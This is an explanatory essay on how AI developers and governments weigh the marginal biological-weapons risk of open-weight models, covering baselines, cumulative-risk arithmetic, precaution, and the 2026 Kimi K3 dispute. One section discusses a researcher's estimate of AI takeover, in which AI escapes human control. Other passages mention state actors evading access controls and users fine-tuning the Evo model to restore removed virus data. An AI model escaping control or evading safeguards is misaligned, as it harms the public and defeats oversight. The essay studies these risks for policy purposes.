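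| Meta, February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Under these provisions, the release of a sufficiently capable open-weight model could give closed developers a reason to relax their safeguards, because people can remove the open model's safeguards.

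Meta's wording also means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model counts as critical, because the catastrophe could still occur using the other. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. Suppose someone works in five asbestos mines owned by different companies, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill without its mine. Some courts would still hold all five companies liable.

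### How small increases accumulate

Critics of post-AI baselines object that each release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but warn that a developer that judges each open-weight release only against earlier ones is on "a slippery slope". Williams and colleagues distinguish two ways the problem can arise: gradually, through a series of small increases in risk that nobody notices, or suddenly, when one careless developer leads many others to lower their safeguards at once.

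The gradual version follows from the formula. Let B₀ be the world before any of the releases, and let Bₙ be the world after n of them. The total increase in risk is the sum of the steps:

R(Bₙ) − R(B₀) = [R(B₁) − R(B₀)] + [R(B₂) − R(B₁)] + … + [R(Bₙ) − R(Bₙ₋₁)].

An assessment against the latest baseline measures only one of the terms in square brackets. An assessment against B₀ measures the whole sum.

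Suppose that an attack starts with a 1 per cent chance of success and that each release raises the current chance by a tenth. After twelve releases the chance is

1% × 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1%.

The first release adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, and the twelfth adds about 0.29. If a regulator permitted any release that added less than 0.5 points to the latest baseline, it would approve the first 17, which together would raise the chance to about 5 per cent. If the regulator instead allowed a total increase of 1 point above the original level, it would reject the eighth release. A developer could also get around the first rule by releasing several slightly improved models instead of one much better model.

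The example shows that an assessment method can miss a large increase in risk. It is not evidence that open-weight models have caused one, and the increases need not continue at the same rate. The risk would level off, for instance, if models helped only with information. Better defences could also reduce the risk between releases.

Still, some organisations that compare models with their rivals take the objection seriously. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels without any clear jump, and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative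 trend warrants a different release threshold.

However, their framework also has a moving baseline, because it recommends lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. As closed models improve, a new model could qualify for lighter checks than one with the same dangerous abilities would have needed a year earlier. The framework partly guards against this with separate "red lines", which are outcomes it treats as unacceptable.

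Some older industries also compare new systems with existing ones. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This rule allows no increase in risk, so small increases cannot add up. They add up when each new system is allowed a small increase and the higher level becomes the next baseline.

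### Whether withholding a model would help

The usual reply is that withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. Tse and colleagues agree that a model that only reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. In the first invented example, withholding the new model would lower the chance of a successful attack only from 2 to 1.9 per cent. If the new model were exactly as useful to attackers as an existing one, withholding it might make no difference. The argument is good when applied to a single release, but it depends on several conditions.

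One assumption behind using existing open models as the baseline is that they are comparable to the new model. Gpt-oss was close to other open-weight models on most biology tests but clearly better on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, so whether they were comparable depended partly on the choice of test. Wallace and colleagues note that models may also differ in how often they invent facts and how easily people can run or adapt them. Two models with the same score are not equally useful to an attacker if only one runs on hardware the attacker can afford. A well-known developer's model might also reach people who had never heard of the existing models.

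The reply also assumes that attackers gain nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models with different strengths may be more useful together. For example, one model might be better at finding relevant research and another at spotting errors in a plan. The new model could then add risk even if it were no better overall than the existing one.

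Developers must also assess the competing model accurately, because overestimating its abilities makes their own release look less harmful than it is. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle even to assess their own models, and that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A closed competitor is especially hard to judge because its developer may keep some safeguards secret. Open-weight models are easier to judge because anyone can download and test them, so the reply is more convincing when they form the baseline.

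Open-weight models are also a more stable baseline because companies can withdraw only closed ones, as Raman and colleagues observe. Suppose a developer justifies an open release by pointing to a closed model with weak safeguards, and the closed model's owner then fixes the safeguards. In the table's figures, the baseline without open-weight models would fall from 1.4 per cent back towards 1 per cent. The open model would still be available, and its marginal risk would rise from 0.6 percentage points towards 1 point even though the model had not changed.

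Even where all these conditions hold, the reply concerns what one developer can achieve alone. In the twelve-release example, if one developer held back and the others carried on, the chance of success would end at about 2.9 per cent instead of 3.1. A rule that stopped everyone after the sixth release would keep it at about 1.8 per cent. A developer can therefore be right that its own restraint would achieve little even when a government is right to want a limit for all developers. The reply is a much weaker argument against such a limit, at least where the government can enforce it.

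### Limits in absolute terms

A limit on total risk needs a fixed baseline and a unit that shows the size of the change. "Ten per cent more risk" could mean a rise from 1 to 1.1 per cent or from 20 to 22 per cent, and the second rise is twenty times as large. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give an example of an absolute limit, under which the likelihood of a specified harm must not increase by more than a set number of percentage points. They add that where AI worsens an existing danger, someone must estimate the existing risk before setting the limit.

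Koessler and colleagues also discuss how to divide a limit among several sources of risk. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three main dangers, such as explosive debris. Regulators replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. By the same arithmetic, a regulator that wanted to keep the total increase from twelve AI releases within 1 percentage point could allow each release an average of only about 0.08 points. Even the first release in the earlier example would exceed that.

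No one can yet measure the risk of a biological attack to anything close to a tenth of a percentage point. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards apply, and use rough risk estimates to decide where to set those thresholds. A company can test for a capability more easily than it can estimate the chance of an attack. A capability threshold also stays in place when a competitor releases a more dangerous model, unless the company has reserved the right to lower its safeguards in response.

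## The case for acting before uplift is shown

Whatever baseline a government chooses, it also has to decide how much evidence it needs before acting. In February 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments as it prepared the report on open-weight models required by the executive order. The most direct reply to Kapoor and colleagues came a month later, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*.

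The Center, which studies biosecurity policy, agreed that marginal risk was an important question, that the RAND and OpenAI studies had found no statistically significant benefit from models, and that writing an attack plan is very different from being able to carry it out. But it argued that what open models could do in 2024 was "a poor proxy" for what they would soon be able to do. Models were improving quickly, and the biologists with GPT-4 had scored higher for accuracy on all five of OpenAI's tasks, though the differences were not significant. Nobody had published a test of language models trained specifically on virology papers, or of language models combined with biological design tools, which are AI models that work with DNA and proteins. Practical obstacles were shrinking too, because machines could do more of the laboratory work and researchers could rent some of those machines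 remotely.

The Center also doubted that a developer's precautions would survive an open release. The developers of Evo, an open biological design tool, left some viruses out of its training data for safety. Less than a month after release, someone trained the model further on data related to viruses that infect humans.

The Center wanted the government to test whether models could help people recreate or design viruses that might cause a pandemic, and to prepare narrow export controls on model weights in case they became necessary. Despite its concerns, it did not ask for immediate restrictions. The Center's forecast has held up better for knowledge than for laboratory work, where trials have not shown a large gain for novices. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Steph Guerra, who was lead author on a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, as saying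 in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

### The premises and the objections to them

The precautionary position holds that policy should act on credible forecasts of catastrophic uplift before anyone has demonstrated it. The argument has five premises:

1. Models are getting better at helping people with biology.
2. A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights.
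3. The worst possible harm is a pandemic.
4. Defence against a new disease is slower than an attack.
5. Proof of uplift may come too late.

Hardly anyone disputes that models are improving, and the sixth step of the marginal-risk framework already covers assumptions about progress. The disagreement is about how much a forecast can justify. Kapoor and colleagues advise policymakers to consider further measures once research has shown a significant marginal risk, and a forecast alone would probably not meet that condition. Forecasters can at least make their claims testable. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) offers nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen, though nobody can fully check them until one occurs.

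Opponents of restrictions also accept that a release is irreversible, but they point out that closed models leak capability too. Users get around safeguards, thieves may steal weights, and competitors can train their own models on a closed model's answers (distillation). In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its closed models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company as saying that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". Still, Anthropic detected and disrupted these five cases, which a developer could not have done if the users had been running an open-weight model on their own computers.

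The severity of a pandemic does not show that one is likely, and restrictions can also do harm. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) warned that restricting open models could reduce outside scrutiny of models, slow safety research and drive investment abroad. Government restrictions on biological data can do similar harm. Guerra proposed giving legitimate scientists tiered access to the most dangerous datasets, because broad restrictions could delay new medicines. If open models speed up medical research, withholding them also leads to deaths, although these are as hard to count as the deaths from a hypothetical attack.

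COVID-19 spread around the world long before the first vaccines were available, which shows how slow defence can be. But governments can also stop an attack before an outbreak begins. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argued that some measures work better at "choke points" downstream of the model. In biology, one such measure is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening can stop an attacker who used an open model, a closed one or none.

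Screening may work better than restrictions on model weights against people who need to order known dangerous material, but it has gaps. Bettelheim and Owens report a warning by researchers from several universities that AI tools can design sequences that screening software misses. The RAND report recommends nine measures that reinforce one another, including controls on information and materials, because none is sufficient alone. A better defence is also a weak argument for releasing a model if governments have not yet put that defence in place.

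The last premise is that proof may come too late, partly because research is slow. NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a new capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated this runway at about six months in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). The Cambridge laboratory trial ran in summer 2025, and its results appeared in 2026. With delays like that, an open-weight model could match the models tested in a trial before the results are known.

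Proof could also come from a real attack. Alexander argues for waiting because he expects a small disaster before a large one. Most bioterrorists have failed, and AI would make attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. An attack that killed two people would then be enough to make governments act. Copies of existing models would still circulate, but governments could stop the release of more dangerous ones. Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack may not come in time.

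Some invented figures illustrate the size of that problem. Suppose that serious attempts happen once every ten years on average, and that models take two years to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of at least one attempt during those two years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. Alexander also expects AI to make attempts more frequent. If they became ten times as frequent, the chance would rise to 1 − e^(−2), or about 86 per cent. Waiting for a warning is therefore reasonable only if attempts become much more common or progress is slow. Even then, an attempt gives no warning if nobody learns that a model helped.

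### An expected-harm calculation

Supporters of precaution often reason in terms of expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose that releasing a model adds a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 that an attack will kill 10 million people. The expected harm is

1/10,000 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year.

If the probability is a hundred times lower, the expected harm falls from 1,000 deaths a year to 10. If the release also saves 100 lives a year by speeding up medical research, the expected result is a net loss of 900 lives a year at the higher probability and a net gain of 90 at the lower one, so the decision depends on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of a hundred.

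Past experience would be of little help in estimating the probability, because even at the higher value there is a 99.9 per cent chance that ten years pass without such an attack. An analyst can instead estimate the probability from its parts, as in this table, which also uses invented figures.

| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Added chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 percentage point | 0.1 points |
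| Chance that a success kills 10 million people | 10% | 10% |
| Added probability per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 10 |

Uplift trials provide evidence only on the second row, and they measure it indirectly, through harmless tasks. They are also far too small to detect small effects. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 6 per cent, a trial would need about 8,000 people in each arm, roughly a hundred times as many as the Cambridge trial had. No trial measures how many people would attempt an attack, or whether releasing a model would increase that number.

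A null result therefore cannot show that the expected harm is low. But the calculation doesn't prove that a release is dangerous either, because a large enough imagined disaster can make almost any technology look unacceptable, however improbable it is. When nobody can measure the probability, the decision depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues place it mainly on those who want restrictions, while supporters of precaution place more of it on those who want to release the model.

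### Accepting a biological risk to reduce a larger one

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the expected harm from releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that releasing them would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than making such models available only with good safeguards. Most of these deaths came from an added chance, somewhat above 0.1 per cent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people. He stressed that the estimate was very uncertain.

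Greenblatt nevertheless thought that the benefits of release probably outweighed this harm. He worried most that very powerful AI systems could escape human control and kill most or all people, and he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies study and modify capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He expected both effects to reduce the risk of a takeover. If a takeover killed 4 billion people, for example, lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points would save 400,000 lives in expectation, which equals his estimate of the bioterrorism deaths over four years.

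He did not campaign for such releases, because the deaths would be a serious harm and the benefit was uncertain. He argued only that people mainly concerned about takeover should not campaign against the releases. He also expected his view to change once models could greatly accelerate AI research, and thought open release would probably be harmful once they could greatly accelerate weapons research.

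The argument replaces one unmeasured probability with another that is even harder to estimate. Nobody has shown that open weights reduce the chance of a takeover by even 0.01 points, and Greenblatt accepts that they could increase it by helping more people advance AI. The benefit would also be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Still, Greenblatt's estimate includes a possible benefit that the framework leaves out, since Kapoor and colleagues set takeover scenarios aside.

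### The dispute after Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, mainly because of cybersecurity and competition with China (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

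The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights after release, but called for protections against "real and demonstrated harms". They argued that open models make AI safer because more people can examine them and because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Their example was cybersecurity, and they did not mention biology. The argument does not apply as easily there, because a company can often repair a software flaw within days of finding it, while protecting a population against a new virus takes far longer.

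Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point in a reply on 27 July. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that sufficiently capable models could let people quickly turn viruses into weapons, while defence would take several years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory safety tests to settle such questions before any model, open or closed, is released.

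Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips that run open models. The most capable version of Kimi K3 needs a cluster of these chips costing several million dollars, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). Replit builds products on other companies' models and benefits from cheaper ones. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to keep the government from deciding which models companies can offer. Reflection also signed. So did Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla, which had all employed co-authors of the 2024 framework paper.

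Critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business of selling access to closed models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his aim. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the positions, since Google and OpenAI also sell closed models and signed the letter after initially staying out.

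The price of the hardware also gives some protection against biological misuse. A lone attacker could hardly run the full Kimi K3 at home and would probably have to rent computing power or use a hosting service, which might notice the misuse. This protection would weaken as smaller models caught up with it.

American restrictions would also have limited reach. Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source in the week Kimi K3 was announced, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

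### When to act

The rules that people have proposed or adopted differ mostly in what happens while the evidence is missing.

| Rule | What triggers action | What happens until then |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | Research shows a significant marginal risk | Governments fund research and hold off on further measures |
| NTIA, 2024 | Risk indicators cross set thresholds, and marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits | Weights remain available while the government monitors |
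| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic cannot establish that a model is far enough below its danger threshold | Ordinary protections apply |
| Amodei, July 2026 | A model is sufficiently capable | Less capable models need no test |

NTIA advised that, for the time being, the government should leave developers free to publish the weights of dual-use foundation models, the executive order's term for large, general models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The government should instead "actively monitor and maintain the capacity to quickly respond to specific risks" by collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it, and should keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights later. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate then or that they never would be. In its chapter on public safety, it stated that no existing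 model offered uplift over openly available information on biological and similar weapons.

NTIA's policy is more cautious than waiting for harm. NTIA wanted officials to treat the abilities of closed models as an early sign of what open models would soon be able to do, because restrictions work best when imposed before a capability reaches an open-weight model. But it admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Without that capacity, the policy amounts to leaving weights unrestricted.

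Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections without having confirmed that the model needed them. Its policy called for these protections if it had not determined that a model was far enough below the threshold, so missing evidence was itself a reason to act. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, which included filters that checked questions and answers for help with weapons, and tighter security against theft of the weights. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

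The developer of an open-weight model cannot easily copy this approach, because filters on a company's own servers do not protect a model that people run elsewhere. The developer could remove dangerous training data, but users might add it back, as the Evo case suggests. Delaying or withholding the weights is more reliable, but it burdens legitimate users much more than adding a filter to a closed model does.

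Mandatory testing is a compromise, since it requires evidence before an irreversible step without assuming that open models are too dangerous. In September 2026 Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks. Experts still disagree about how urgent the danger is. In a survey cited by Bettelheim and Owens, 70 per cent of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese article from the same month, reported that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

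*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, who also co-wrote the framework paper, favors making society more resilient over limiting who can have the technology, because limits concentrate power and create single points of failure. Testing is compatible with that view if it only informs defenders, but not if a regulator uses the results to keep many models closed. Amodei's post does not specify which test result should stop a release. A regulator that relied on knowledge tests might block many models, while one that waited for a clear laboratory result might block none.
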